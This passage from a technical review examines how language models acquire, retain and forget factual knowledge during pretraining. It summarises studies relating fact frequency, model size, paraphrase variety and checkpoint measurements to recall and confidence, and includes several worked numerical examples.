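| 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
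| 100 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The curve is above zero for facts that the search never found, perhaps because the search missed some mentions or because a model can guess from similar facts. The curve is clearly too low for common facts. On facts with at least 1,024 sentences, the smaller model was right 89% of the time and the larger one 85%. The larger model did better only on facts with fewer sentences, where it scored 33% and the smaller one 29%. This suggests that a larger model mainly gains rarer facts, although all the models in the study had fewer than half a billion parameters.

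In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. For each fact in each language, they counted the training documents that contained both of the names the fact connects, as written in that language. They then grouped facts with similar counts, because the model gets a single fact either right or wrong. After 1.7 trillion training tokens, the logarithm of the count had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of facts in a group that the model recalled. Averaging within groups hides most of the variation between individual facts.

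Predicting whether the model would recall an individual fact was harder. For each language, Liu and colleagues looked for the document count that best separated the facts the model recalled from those it missed. In English the best threshold was 108 documents, and predictions based on it were right for 82% of the facts. But the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, so predicting success every time would have been almost as accurate.

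The best threshold also varied from 12 documents in Spanish to 3,485 in Arabic. One reason is that languages with the same alphabet share names. A search for "France" and "Paris" finds both English and French documents, so the French count includes English text. Another is that a model can apply what it learned in English to other languages. In Arabic, the model recalled 209 facts with counts below the threshold. Liu and colleagues attribute most of these cases to transfer from English. They found that the model's representations of a prompt and its English translation were more similar for these facts than for rare facts it missed. But many of the facts were about relations with few possible answers, such as continent and religion, where a guess is most likely to be right.

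### Do mentions under another name help?

A linked count adds up mentions of an entity under all its names, which makes sense only if a model can use what it learned under one name to answer a question that uses another. Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can do this by changing only the name in the question. Pythia-12B correctly identified David Guetta as a DJ, but identified Jack Back, Guetta's pseudonym, as an actor. In a preliminary test with that model, changing the name made a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right in 24% of cases. Across 13 models, different spellings caused fewer changes than abbreviations and alternative names.

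They then counted how often the training text mentioned each entity under any name and how often it used the particular name in the question. The two counts rise together, so they calculated partial correlations, which measure the relation between accuracy and one count while holding the other constant. For Pythia-12B these were:

| Name in the question | All mentions of the entity | Mentions under that name |
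|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's main title | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Another name | 0.146 | 0.064 |

Mentions under other names therefore seem to help. When questions used the main title, only the total count was clearly related to accuracy, while the frequency of an alternative name had a small effect of its own. All these correlations are weak, partly because they concern individual questions rather than groups. They also cover only 4,284 of the dataset's 30,560 fact-name pairs, because Nishida and colleagues left out cases where the linker hadn't found the name in the text.

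### Combining model size and topic frequency

More text about a subject and more parameters both improve recall, so it would be useful to know how much of one can replace the other. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked language models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from energy, with 8.6 million works in the catalogue OpenAlex, to school dropout prevention in rural areas, with 32. An automated system checked each reference against several databases and gave it a quality score from 0 to 1, which combined the accuracy of details such as the title, authors and year with relevance to the topic.

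For 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, they fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

P is the number of parameters in billions, and S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex. For a model with 70 billion parameters and a topic with 10,000 works, z is 2.73 + 1.84 − 5.19 = −0.62, which gives a predicted quality of 0.35. Ten times as many parameters would raise the predicted quality to 0.70, while ten times as many works would raise it to 0.46.

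The formula explains 60% of the variance over 384 combinations of model and topic. Model size alone explains 42%, and the number of works adds 18%. Smith and colleagues also fitted straight lines, which gave smaller effects because they average over the flat ends of the sigmoid. In these fits, a tenfold increase in parameters raised quality by 0.22 within the Llama family, and a tenfold increase in works raised it by 0.08 across all families. At its steepest point, the sigmoid has slopes of 0.37 for parameters and 0.12 for works. Taken literally, the formula implies that a model with a tenth of the parameters would need about 1,600 times as much literature on a topic to reach the same quality.

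Smith and colleagues explain the shape of the curve by comparing a fact to a signal that has to be stronger than the noise around it. A network can store more facts than it has internal dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. When the network retrieves one fact, the overlap adds a little of the others. If the directions are nearly random, the typical overlap between two of them is about 1/√N, where N is the number of dimensions available for facts. With 10,000 dimensions it is 0.01, and with 40,000 it is 0.005. More mentions strengthen the signal and a larger network weakens the noise. The model recalls a fact when:

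f^b > 1/√N

Here f is the frequency of the fact and b determines how quickly the signal grows with it. A fact too rare for a small network can be above the limit in a large one. Consistent with this, the same study found that the papers Llama 3.1 8B correctly recalled had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter base model. Well below the limit, models fell back on common patterns. Qwen3 8B, for instance, named an author called Smith, real or invented, in all 24 topics.

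The data don't show that superposition causes this pattern. Smith and colleagues chose the sigmoid because it is convenient and stays between 0 and 1, and other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. S is also only a proxy for frequency in training text that they couldn't inspect. A topic with more papers has more separate facts to learn, not just more mentions of each one. The number of works also affects how hard the task is. A model asked for ten references on energy can choose from millions of works, but ten references on dropout prevention in rural areas would be almost a third of the works catalogued on that topic. Some of the effect of S may therefore have nothing to do with how well the model learned a particular reference.

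### How many facts fit into a model

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated the limit on storage more directly by training models on biographies of invented people. The models could store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Storing which of 200 cities a person was born in takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. At two bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model could hold 14 billion bits, which Allen-Zhu and Li estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined.

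That capacity depends on repetition. The models reached two bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only one bit after 100. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were unrelated junk text and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, they stored about three-quarters as much. Adding a special token at the start of every useful passage cut the loss at 100 exposures from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, which suggests that models can learn which sources contain knowledge worth storing.

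A base model can therefore miss a rare fact even if it has enough parameters to store it. On the web, a fact that appears 100 times is surrounded by far more unrelated text than in this experiment. But the experiment's exact figures come from uniform, invented facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares its estimate with a later one of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models.

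### Does the count cause the recall?

A correlation between count and accuracy could have another cause, since common facts may be easier to guess or may appear in clearer, better-written text. The best test is to change the training text and train the model again. Allen-Zhu and Li did this with invented facts, choosing how often each one appeared, and Kandpal and colleagues did it with real facts.

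They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a corpus of web text. Then they grouped trivia questions by how many documents mentioned both the subject and the answer (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) and chose 100 questions from each group. They deleted all such documents for the chosen questions and trained a new model on what was left. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that had many of these documents but hardly changed on those that had few, most of which the original model had already got wrong.

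The drop in accuracy is good evidence that the deleted documents were responsible for much of the model's accuracy on common facts. But the deletions removed about 30% of the corpus, and the new model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues report results only for the questions whose documents they deleted. Results for other questions would have shown how much of the drop came from the shorter training. Deleting every document also can't show how accuracy changes when a count falls from 1,000 to 100.

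Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to estimate how these counts affect predictions without retraining the models. They studied 32 masked language models, which fill in a hidden word, and asked whether these models tend to choose the object that shares the most sentences with the subject, regardless of the question. In their corpus, the browser Safari shared 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google. They compared how often a model predicted the object with the highest count and the one with the second highest after the same prompt. They also included prompts for which the usual answer is wrong, such as "Safari was sold to".

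To keep differences in the size of the counts from distorting the result, they sorted the counts into five bands and used a standard formula from causal inference:

P(prediction | do(top companion)) = sum over bands of P(prediction | top companion, band) × P(band)

The "do" means that an experimenter makes the object the top companion, rather than just observing that it is. Being the top companion made an object 18.5 percentage points more likely to be BERT-base's prediction. The effect was 5.8 points in a RoBERTa model and within half a point of zero in networks with random weights. It would be 0.2 points for a hypothetical model that always gives the right answer. Averaged over 25 versions of BERT, the effect ranged from almost nothing for occupations to 58 points for manufacturers.

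The estimate is causal only if the analysis includes everything that affects both the counts and the predictions, which nobody can check from the same data. Apple and Safari share many sentences because Apple makes Safari, and that relation also affects sentences that name only one of them. If those sentences make the model predict Apple, the method wrongly attributes the prediction to the sentences that name both. The prompts with unusual questions still show something accuracy alone can't, which is that frequent co-occurrence can strengthen an association without teaching the model which relation it stands for. In one example, a model completed "Paris is not the capital of" with "France".

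### From accuracy to confidence

A higher count can improve accuracy without increasing the average margin. Suppose four common facts each have a truth margin of 0.5, while four rare ones have margins of 6, 6, −0.1 and −0.1. The model gets all the common facts right and only half of the rare ones, but the rare facts have a larger average margin, 2.95 compared with 0.5.

The count of the true answer is also probably insufficient to predict confidence. If a model exactly reproduced the frequencies in its corpus, the truth margin would be the logarithm of the ratio of the true answer's count to the false answer's count. The margin would be ln 9, or about 2.2, with 90 true and 10 false continuations, and the same with 9,000 and 1,000. The additional text could help a real model learn the fact, but the eventual margin would depend on the ratio. Text about famous subjects may well contain more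 true statements and also more mentions of plausible wrong answers. Elazar and colleagues' result fits this argument, because it concerns which object appears most often with the subject, among objects with counts in the same band.

The most direct evidence about confidence comes from *Popular but Wrong* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025), which asked six post-trained models who directed a film or performed a song, and three of them where a basketball player was born. The study measured confidence as the average probability of the answer's tokens, and counted the Wikipedia documents that mentioned both the subject and the model's answer, right or wrong. Among wrong answers about films and songs, partial rank correlations between this count and confidence ranged from 0.14 to 0.66. The models were more confident in a wrong name if it often appeared with the subject, as a film's producer might. For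 basketball players the relation disappeared, perhaps because the players and cities appeared together in so few documents.

Frequency explains only some of these mistakes, since just 20% to 40% of the wrong answers appeared with the subject in more documents than the right answer did. Ni and colleagues also say that wrong answers tend to be more popular than the right ones, but in ChatGPT's answers about films, the median wrong director had Wikipedia pages in 5 languages, compared with 21 for the median right one.

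A model's accuracy can vary widely with the popularity of the answer it chooses while its confidence barely changes. In a multiple-choice test, *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) found that accuracy fell from 45% when models chose the least popular names to 3% when they chose the most popular, while average confidence stayed between 0.54 and 0.59.

The studies therefore support different claims:

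| Study | Count | Measured in the model | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | Documents with both entities | Accuracy | Mainly base |
| Christoph and colleagues | Sentences with both names | Accuracy | Small base |
| Liu and colleagues | Documents with both names | Accuracy | Base |
| Nishida and colleagues | Mentions of the subject | Accuracy | Base, for the counts |
| Elazar and colleagues | Sentences with both names | Choice of answer | Masked |
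| Smith and colleagues | Works on the topic | Quality of references | 16, one labelled as base |
| Mozafari and colleagues | Mentions of the entity | Judgments of popularity | Post-trained |
| Ni and colleagues | Wikipedia documents with both names | Probability of the answer | Post-trained |

Mozafari and colleagues come closest to showing that a model retains information about the counts themselves. They asked two Olmo models which of two entities was more popular and combined the answers into a ranking. For rare entities, the larger model's ranking had a correlation of 0.31 with the number of mentions in the training text, three times as high as the correlation between Wikipedia page views and mentions. But a model can roughly estimate how often a name appears without having learned any particular fact about the entity.

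None of these studies relates a base model's truth margin to how often the fact appears. Christoph and colleagues had most of what this requires, because their test calculates the likelihood of every candidate answer before picking the highest. One could use those scores to compare the true answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer with the counts for both. If the ratio of the counts predicted the lead better than the true answer's count alone, that would suggest that competition between answers matters more for confidence than the amount of text about a fact.

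## Planting facts in a training run and watching confidence grow and fade

Experimenters can measure how much each exposure to a fact changes a model's confidence by inventing facts and inserting them into its training text. Counts from an existing corpus can't isolate this effect, because common facts also differ from rare ones in other ways. An invented fact appears only where the experimenters insert it, so they control the number of exposures. If each fact in one group appears ten times and each fact in a similar group appears once, a clear difference in confidence must come from the extra exposures.

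The experimenter can train a model from scratch on a corpus that includes the invented facts, or add the facts when resuming training from a checkpoint. Resuming takes much less compute and allows comparisons between early and late training. The spacing of exposures matters as well as their number, since a model has more time to forget between exposures 10,000 steps apart than 100 steps apart. The training text can repeat the same words or paraphrase them, and the test can use the exact training sentence, a rewording, or a question that requires combining several facts.

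A model can assign a higher probability to the right answer after training without having learned the fact. In experiments with *FictionalQA*, a 2025 dataset of invented documents and questions, some of the increase may have come from learning the general style of the documents. Testing the model on similar invented facts that were left out of training helps measure this effect.

### The effect of a single exposure

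Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, used GPT-4 to write 120 Wikipedia-style passages about things that don't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. They inserted these passages into the training of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, resuming from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. A passage replaced part of one sequence in a batch of 2,048 sequences, or about 4.2 million tokens. The rest of the text was OLMo's normal training data.

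Forty passages appeared ten times in identical wording, once every 100 steps. Another 40 appeared on the same schedule but were paraphrased differently each time, and the last 40 appeared only once. Training then continued for 1,500 steps without any of the passages. Each condition used different passages, so small differences between conditions may partly come from the passages themselves.

For each passage, there were 15 test sentences with the final phrase missing. Five came straight from the passage, five were rewordings, and five required the model to combine information from several sentences. Chang and colleagues recorded the log-probability of the missing phrase after every training step. They measured the gain from an exposure as:

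gain = highest log p(answer) in the next 50 steps − log p(answer) just before the exposure

They used the highest value within 50 steps because the optimiser carries part of each update into later steps, so an exposure takes a while to have its full effect.

The log-probability rose sharply after each exposure and then fell until the next one. It didn't fall all the way back, so gains accumulated over the ten exposures. The gains were largest for exact sentences and smallest for combined facts. With paraphrased passages, the model did almost as well on reworded sentences as on exact ones. Identical passages produced larger gains on all three tests, but the model forgot them faster, and by the end levels were similar in the two conditions.

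The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the smaller one. The stage of training made little difference to this gain, even when Chang and colleagues used the same learning rate (which scales the weight updates) for all three checkpoints. A model trained on 1.5 trillion tokens doesn't seem to learn a new fact from a single exposure any better than it did at 170 billion. Chang and colleagues suggest that longer training helps because the model encounters more facts, more often.

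### How quickly the gain fades

To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated how much of the total gain remained t steps after the peak that followed the last exposure:

share retained = (log p at t steps after the peak − log p before the first exposure) ÷ (log p at the peak − log p before the first exposure)

If the log-probability was −6.0 before the first exposure, −4.0 at the peak and −4.8 some time later, the model has retained 1.2/2.0, or 60%, of the gain. The retained share fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of time:

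change in share retained ≈ −a × log₁₀(later time ÷ earlier time)

With a = 0.25, the model loses a quarter of the original gain between steps 10 and 100, and another quarter between steps 100 and 1,000. Chang and colleagues call this a power law, although the formula describes logarithmic decay. They extended the line to estimate when nothing would remain. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model at the 500-billion-token checkpoint:

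| Test | a, identical text | a, paraphrases | Tokens until gain is gone, identical text | Tokens until gain is gone, paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sentence | 0.25 | 0.21 | 105 billion | 234 billion |
| Reworded sentence | 0.25 | 0.23 | 95 billion | 87 billion |
| Combined facts | 0.20 | 0.15 | 209 billion | 759 billion |

Paraphrasing usually slowed forgetting. At the last checkpoint, however, the model forgot reworded sentences at the same rate in both conditions, and it forgot combined facts faster after paraphrases. The times in the last two columns are very uncertain because the experiment followed forgetting for only about 6 billion tokens, and even the shortest estimate extrapolates to nearly 14 times that length.

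Chang and colleagues use these estimates to explain why models fail to learn rare facts. If a model loses the gain from one exposure before the next, the gains never accumulate, however long training lasts. The learnability threshold is their term for the longest interval between exposures that still allows learning. In a corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, about the amount used to pretrain Olmo 3, a fact that appears every 105 billion tokens appears 56 times. Chang and colleagues caution that the real threshold may differ from their estimates and probably varies between facts. They didn't test it by spacing exposures that far apart.

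Batch size also affects forgetting. When Chang and colleagues cut it from 2,048 sequences to 128, the estimated time to lose the gain on identical sentences fell from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion. Much of this 37-fold drop occurs because each step covers a sixteenth as many tokens. Measured in training steps, the time fell from about 25,000 to 11,000.

### A worked example of gain and decay

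The following numbers are invented. Suppose each exposure raises the log-probability of a true answer by 0.40, and a quarter of that gain disappears with every tenfold increase in the number of steps. After t steps, 0.40 × (1 − 0.25 log₁₀ t) remains, which is 0.20 after 100 steps, 0.10 after 1,000 and nothing after 10,000. If the gains from separate exposures simply add up, the total just before the next exposure is:

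| Steps between exposures | After 1 exposure | After 10 exposures | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.34 | 4.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 5,000 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a false answer starts 3 logits ahead and its log-probability doesn't change. The fact that appears every 100 steps ends up with a truth margin of +1.20. The one that appears every 1,000 steps never gets above about −2.66 before the next exposure. Its total stops growing because each new exposure only replaces what has faded from earlier ones. In this model, a fact's eventual margin depends on how often it appears, and training longer at the same frequency doesn't raise it.

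That conclusion depends on the gains fading to exactly zero. If a small part of each gain were permanent, the gains for rare facts would slowly add up, and 1,500 steps of forgetting are too few to rule this out. The example also assumes that the probability of the false answer stays the same. Chang and colleagues measured only the probability of the true answer, so their results don't show whether the truth margin grew by the same amount. A passage about Zorgon's government could make Zorgon's name more likely in any sentence about Mars, including false ones.

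### Before a model can learn facts about individuals

OLMo could already recall many facts at the checkpoints where Chang and colleagues began. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied how this ability develops by training a model with 44 million parameters from scratch on biographies of invented people. Their standard set-up had 64,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and home city. Whenever a person came up in training, a program wrote a new biography by choosing one of 20 sentence patterns for each attribute and shuffling the sentences. This happened about 32 times per person over 16,000 training steps. The tests on each person used sentence patterns that had never appeared with that person in training.

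They compared the model's loss with that of an ideal model that has learned how common each attribute is but nothing about individual people. With 200 equally common universities, this ideal model gives each one a probability of 1/200, for a loss of ln 200, or about 5.3. If the trained model's loss is lower than that, it has learned something about particular people.

Training went through three phases. First, the model very quickly learned the general distribution of attributes. Its loss then stayed near the level of the ideal model, and it gave almost no correct answers about individuals. Finally, the loss fell again as the model learned which attributes belonged to which people. The same pattern appeared with different learning rates, batch sizes and model sizes, and in a network that didn't use attention.

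The length of the middle plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people. Doubling the population halves how often each person appears, which suggests that the model needs a certain number of biographies per person before it associates attributes with individuals. During the plateau, the network also develops the attention patterns it needs to connect an attribute to a name. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had already passed the plateau, the new model skipped the plateau.

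This may be why OLMo learned from the first exposure to an invented passage. By 170 billion tokens, it had probably developed a general mechanism for recalling facts. The smaller OLMo model was much less stable at that checkpoint than later, which would fit a mechanism that was still developing.

### Frequent facts can help the model learn rare ones

Uneven frequencies shortened the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues sampled the i-th person with probability proportional to 1/i^α. With α = 0, everyone is equally common. With α = 0.7, the first person appears five times as often as the tenth. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8, regardless of population size. The model could develop its recall mechanism on the common people and then use it for everyone else.

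After the plateau, however, uneven frequencies slow learning because the model sees too little of the rarest people. Zucchet and colleagues therefore tried training on a small group first and then on the whole population equally. With 128,000 people, this gave 95% accuracy. Training on 83,000 of them throughout gave 98% accuracy on that group, but only 63% across the whole population.

These experiments suggest that a model's confidence in a fact depends on more than the fact's count. A rare fact may benefit from common facts of the same kind, even if they don't mention its subject. Two facts with the same count could then have different margins because one belongs to a type the model has already learned to recall.

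### Confident answers about people the model has never seen

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the model on 16,000 people who never appeared in training. The best it could do for them was to predict from the general distribution of attributes. Soon after the plateau, as the model began to learn about individuals in its training data, it also began to give confident, false answers about people it had not seen in training. Its loss on them rose above that of the ideal model with no knowledge of individuals.

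Suppose the model gives one arbitrary university a probability of 0.60 and spreads the remaining 0.40 evenly over the other 199. Its choice will be right only once in 200 times, and its average loss will be 6.2, compared with 5.3 if it spread the probability evenly over all 200.

The model was less confident about these people than about those it had seen. On average, it gave its top answer a lower probability and spread the rest more widely. Its confidence was therefore some indication of whether it knew a person, but it still favored one university when it should have had no preference, since the universities were equally common.

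This seems to conflict with the finding that base models are often well calibrated. But calibration comes from reducing the loss on text like the training data, and after the first pass, the model trained only on people it had already seen. Overconfidence about strangers cost it almost nothing. Web text keeps introducing new names, which should give a model more reason to be cautious with them. Zucchet and colleagues report, however, that gradually increasing the population barely changed the result, so new names alone may not be enough. (This problem is separate from the statistical lower bound on errors about rare facts, which applies even to calibrated models.)

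When Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on biographies of new people, it lost much of its performance on the original people within a few hundred steps, well before it learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies only partly prevented this. The forgetting was more severe than in OLMo, probably because the new biographies replaced most or all of the training text, while Chang and colleagues changed only a tiny part of OLMo's.

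### What different wordings add

A model can memorise a sentence perfectly and still be unable to answer a question about the fact in it. Allen-Zhu and Li demonstrated this in an earlier experiment with 100,000 invented people. They trained models on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. In the simplest version, each person had one biography that never changed. The model saw each one hundreds of times and predicted the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time, but answered fewer than 10% of the test questions correctly:

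| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, always identical | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, with the facts in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, with the order shuffled | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to predict each attribute from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. With one fixed biography per person, the classifier could hardly predict the employer until the word just before the employer's name. The model had linked the employer to all the preceding text, including the birth date and university, and a question that gives only the person's name doesn't contain those cues. With varied biographies, the classifier could predict nearly every attribute as soon as the model had read the person's name.

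A fact could therefore have a very large margin after the exact words of a training document and almost none after a direct question. Allen-Zhu and Li measured accuracy after fine-tuning, so their results don't show how large this difference would be in a base model. They also found that giving some people varied biographies improved the model's answers about people who had only one. This is further evidence that training on well-covered subjects helps a model answer questions about poorly covered ones.

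In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) separated variety from repetition in a much smaller experiment. They reduced 100 facts to pairs of tokens and inserted them into sequences of random background tokens generated by ten templates. Each fact appeared with one to nine of the templates, but the total number of exposures stayed roughly the same. Their four-layer model took longer to learn facts that appeared with more templates. After 3,000 steps, a moderate number of templates worked best. By 16,000 steps, the models trained with the most variety had caught up.

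With only one or two templates per fact, the model often failed to recall facts in unfamiliar templates, and further training didn't help. It did much better if the answer always came at the same position. A network of the same size learned to generalise from more varied text, so the failure wasn't due to a lack of capacity. Variety can therefore reduce confidence early in training but still be necessary for confidence that doesn't depend on the wording. The form of each statement may matter too, as results from *FictionalQA* suggest that models don't necessarily learn a fact fastest from its shortest, plainest statement.

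### Updating facts about common and rare subjects

In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026) continued training three models on new versions of about 9,200 Wikipedia pages. They chose 50 common and 50 rare people and places and asked the models ten questions about each one after every pass through the pages. They scored each reply by the share of the correct answer's words that appeared in it, and counted a subject as learned if its average score was at least 60%.

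The training loss fell steadily, but scores on the questions rose and fell. The models repeatedly learned and forgot facts about common subjects but learned little or nothing about many of the rare ones. Even the rare subjects appeared in at least 1,000 documents in OLMo's original training text. In a longer run with only the subjects' main pages, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's score reached about 38% within five passes, then dropped to between 20% and 23% and stayed there for the rest of the 100 passes.

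These results support the idea that earlier exposure makes new facts easier to learn, but they are weaker evidence about forgetting in pretraining. All three models were instruction-tuned, and Mousavi and colleagues trained only small additions to part of the network. They also used two sequences per batch, which could speed up forgetting if the batch-size effect in OLMo applies here. Their measure also counts a score that moves from 59% to 61% and back as learning and then forgetting.

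The drop in the long run may have occurred because training on plain Wikipedia text made the Llama model worse at following instructions. That would lower its scores on the factual questions even if it still had the information. Its accuracy on unrelated multiple-choice questions also fell over the first ten passes, from 50% to below 30%. Measuring the truth margin with a sentence-completion prompt would have helped to distinguish a loss of facts from a weaker ability to follow instructions.

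### Do these results apply to full-scale pretraining?

The experiments differ widely in how closely they resemble ordinary pretraining:

| Study | Models | Rest of the training text | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 1 and 7 billion parameters | Ordinary pretraining text | Probability of the answer |
| Zucchet and colleagues | Mainly 44 million | None | Loss, accuracy and probability |
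| Allen-Zhu and Li | 124 to 682 million | None | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
| Behnia and colleagues | Four layers | Random background tokens | Choice of answer |
| Mousavi and colleagues | 1 to 8 billion, instruction-tuned | None | Words shared with the answer |

The finding that confidence rises after an exposure and then falls is the result most likely to apply to large models. Chang and colleagues observed it in a 7-billion-parameter model under nearly normal training conditions. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) reports a similar pattern for whole batches of text in a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 210 billion tokens. The model's probabilities for the text in a batch jumped after it trained on that batch, and then much of the gain disappeared.

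Bordt and Pawelczyk also planted invented facts throughout this run. Every 1,000 steps, a program measured the probability the model gave to the answers and adjusted how often the facts would appear in later text, to keep that probability close to a rising target. The probability ended at 0.05, below the target of 0.08, and the model answered 25% of the questions correctly. The invented material made up only about 0.01% of the training text. This shows that exposures can build up factual knowledge over a full training run, though the program added more text about the facts when the probability fell below the target, and an ordinary corpus isn't adjusted this way.

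Exact thresholds are much less likely to carry over. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with web text and trained models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. When biographies made up 20% of the text, a 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of them, even after training on each one about 3,000 times. When the share rose above 30%, accuracy began to climb. The loss on the biographies showed a similar threshold, so the effect didn't come only from scoring answers as right or wrong.

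They attribute this to competition for space in the network. A model with limited capacity lowers its loss most by storing whatever helps it predict the most text. A fact is worth storing only if it appears often enough to help more than the web-text patterns that could use the same capacity. Larger models have already captured the most useful of those patterns, so they have room for rarer facts. In a test with biographies of varying frequency, the minimum frequency for learning a fact was proportional to 1/M^1.15, where M is model size. A model ten times as large could therefore learn facts about 14 times as rare.

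Forgetting between exposures probably doesn't explain the 70-million-parameter result by itself. Each biography appeared about every 170 million tokens, a tiny fraction of the intervals that Chang and colleagues estimated for OLMo. A much smaller model could forget far faster, but capacity is the simpler explanation because the threshold moved with model size roughly as the theory predicted. In practice, a fact may have to appear often enough both to outpace forgetting and to be worth the capacity it uses.

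A small model can therefore fail to learn a fact that a larger one would learn from the same text, so small experiments are a poor guide to how many exposures a full-scale model needs. The biographies are also unusually uniform, with the same few attributes for everyone and no contradictory statements. Real facts vary in how often they appear, how predictable they are and how many plausible alternatives they have. *LMEnt* (2025) tracked real facts in a 1-billion-parameter model and found that it kept learning some and forgetting others throughout training, which suggests that this instability isn't limited to invented facts.

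## Reading saved checkpoints to see when confidence forms

Olmo 3 7B's accuracy on 4,960 trivia questions rose only from 64.8% to 65.6% over the last tenth of the model's first pretraining stage. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, found that the model began answering 289 questions correctly in that time and stopped answering 249 others correctly. Researchers can see such changes only by testing several saved checkpoints on the same questions. This method needs no new training and covers real facts in ordinary text, but researchers can't control when a fact appears and have to use whichever checkpoints the developers saved.

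### Choosing checkpoints and fixing the test

Preferences change fastest at the start of training, so checkpoints should be close together early on and further apart later. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, tested 26 checkpoints of each OLMo-2 model, one every 1,000 steps up to step 10,000 and then at growing intervals. Even these checkpoints can start too late, because the first public one for the 32-billion-parameter model had already trained on 9 billion tokens. They therefore repeated the first 1,000 steps of the 1-billion-parameter run. Ai2 has also released an early-training version of the 1-billion-parameter model, with 37 checkpoints, one every 1,000 steps from step 0 to step 36,000. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses this version. Pythia is better for studying the very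 beginning of training because it has 11 checkpoints from before step 1,000.

The questions, wordings, solved examples and distractors should stay the same at every checkpoint. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, show how much the apparent date of learning depends on the format. They followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, 100 of them from pretraining, and asked about each fact in six formats with ten wordings per format. They counted a fact as present once the probability of the right answer's first token, adjusted for chance, averaged more than 0.6. In 47.9% of the cases they could test, a fact the model could recall in one format was unavailable in another format it had learned to handle, which shouldn't happen if the model stores each fact once for all formats. Facts that first appeared in formats where the model writes the answer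 usually carried over to the others, but transfer in the other direction was less common. A researcher who switched from sentence completion to lettered options halfway through a run could easily mistake the effect of the switch for learning or forgetting.

For each question and checkpoint, it is best to save the log-probabilities of the true answer and every distractor, along with the model's own top answer. Accuracy, truth margins and calibration can then be calculated separately, and one may change without the others.

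### Noise, learning-rate decay and changes in the data

Neighbouring checkpoints can differ just because of noise. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied over a range of 1.7 percentage points in the last 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter run. Tests whose scores varied more between checkpoints also tended to vary more between runs with different starting weights or a different order of text. Researchers can therefore estimate noise by comparing neighbouring checkpoints instead of training the model again.

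Noise is a bigger problem for individual facts. Suppose a fact has a stable truth margin of 0.1, but each checkpoint adds random variation with a standard deviation of 0.3. The measured margin will be negative 37% of the time, so two independent measurements will give different answers about 47% of the time. The model would appear to keep learning and forgetting the fact. With a stable margin of 2, the same variation would almost never change the answer.

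Averaging over several neighbouring checkpoints helps separate real differences from noise, as does using probabilities instead of right-or-wrong scores. Heineman and colleagues divided the spread of scores between models by the noise within a run. On TriviaQA, this ratio rose from 27.9 to 61.8 when they replaced accuracy with the log-probability of the right answer per byte of text. On MMLU, it rose from 9.8 to 35.9. This log-probability ignores the false answers, so these figures don't show how noisy a truth margin would be.

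The training recipe can also change during a run. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, which makes each update smaller and may let the weights settle. A fact's margin could then grow without any new text about it. Developers may change the data mixture at the same time, as they did in the open model Marin 8B. Wang and colleagues report its accuracy at six named checkpoints:

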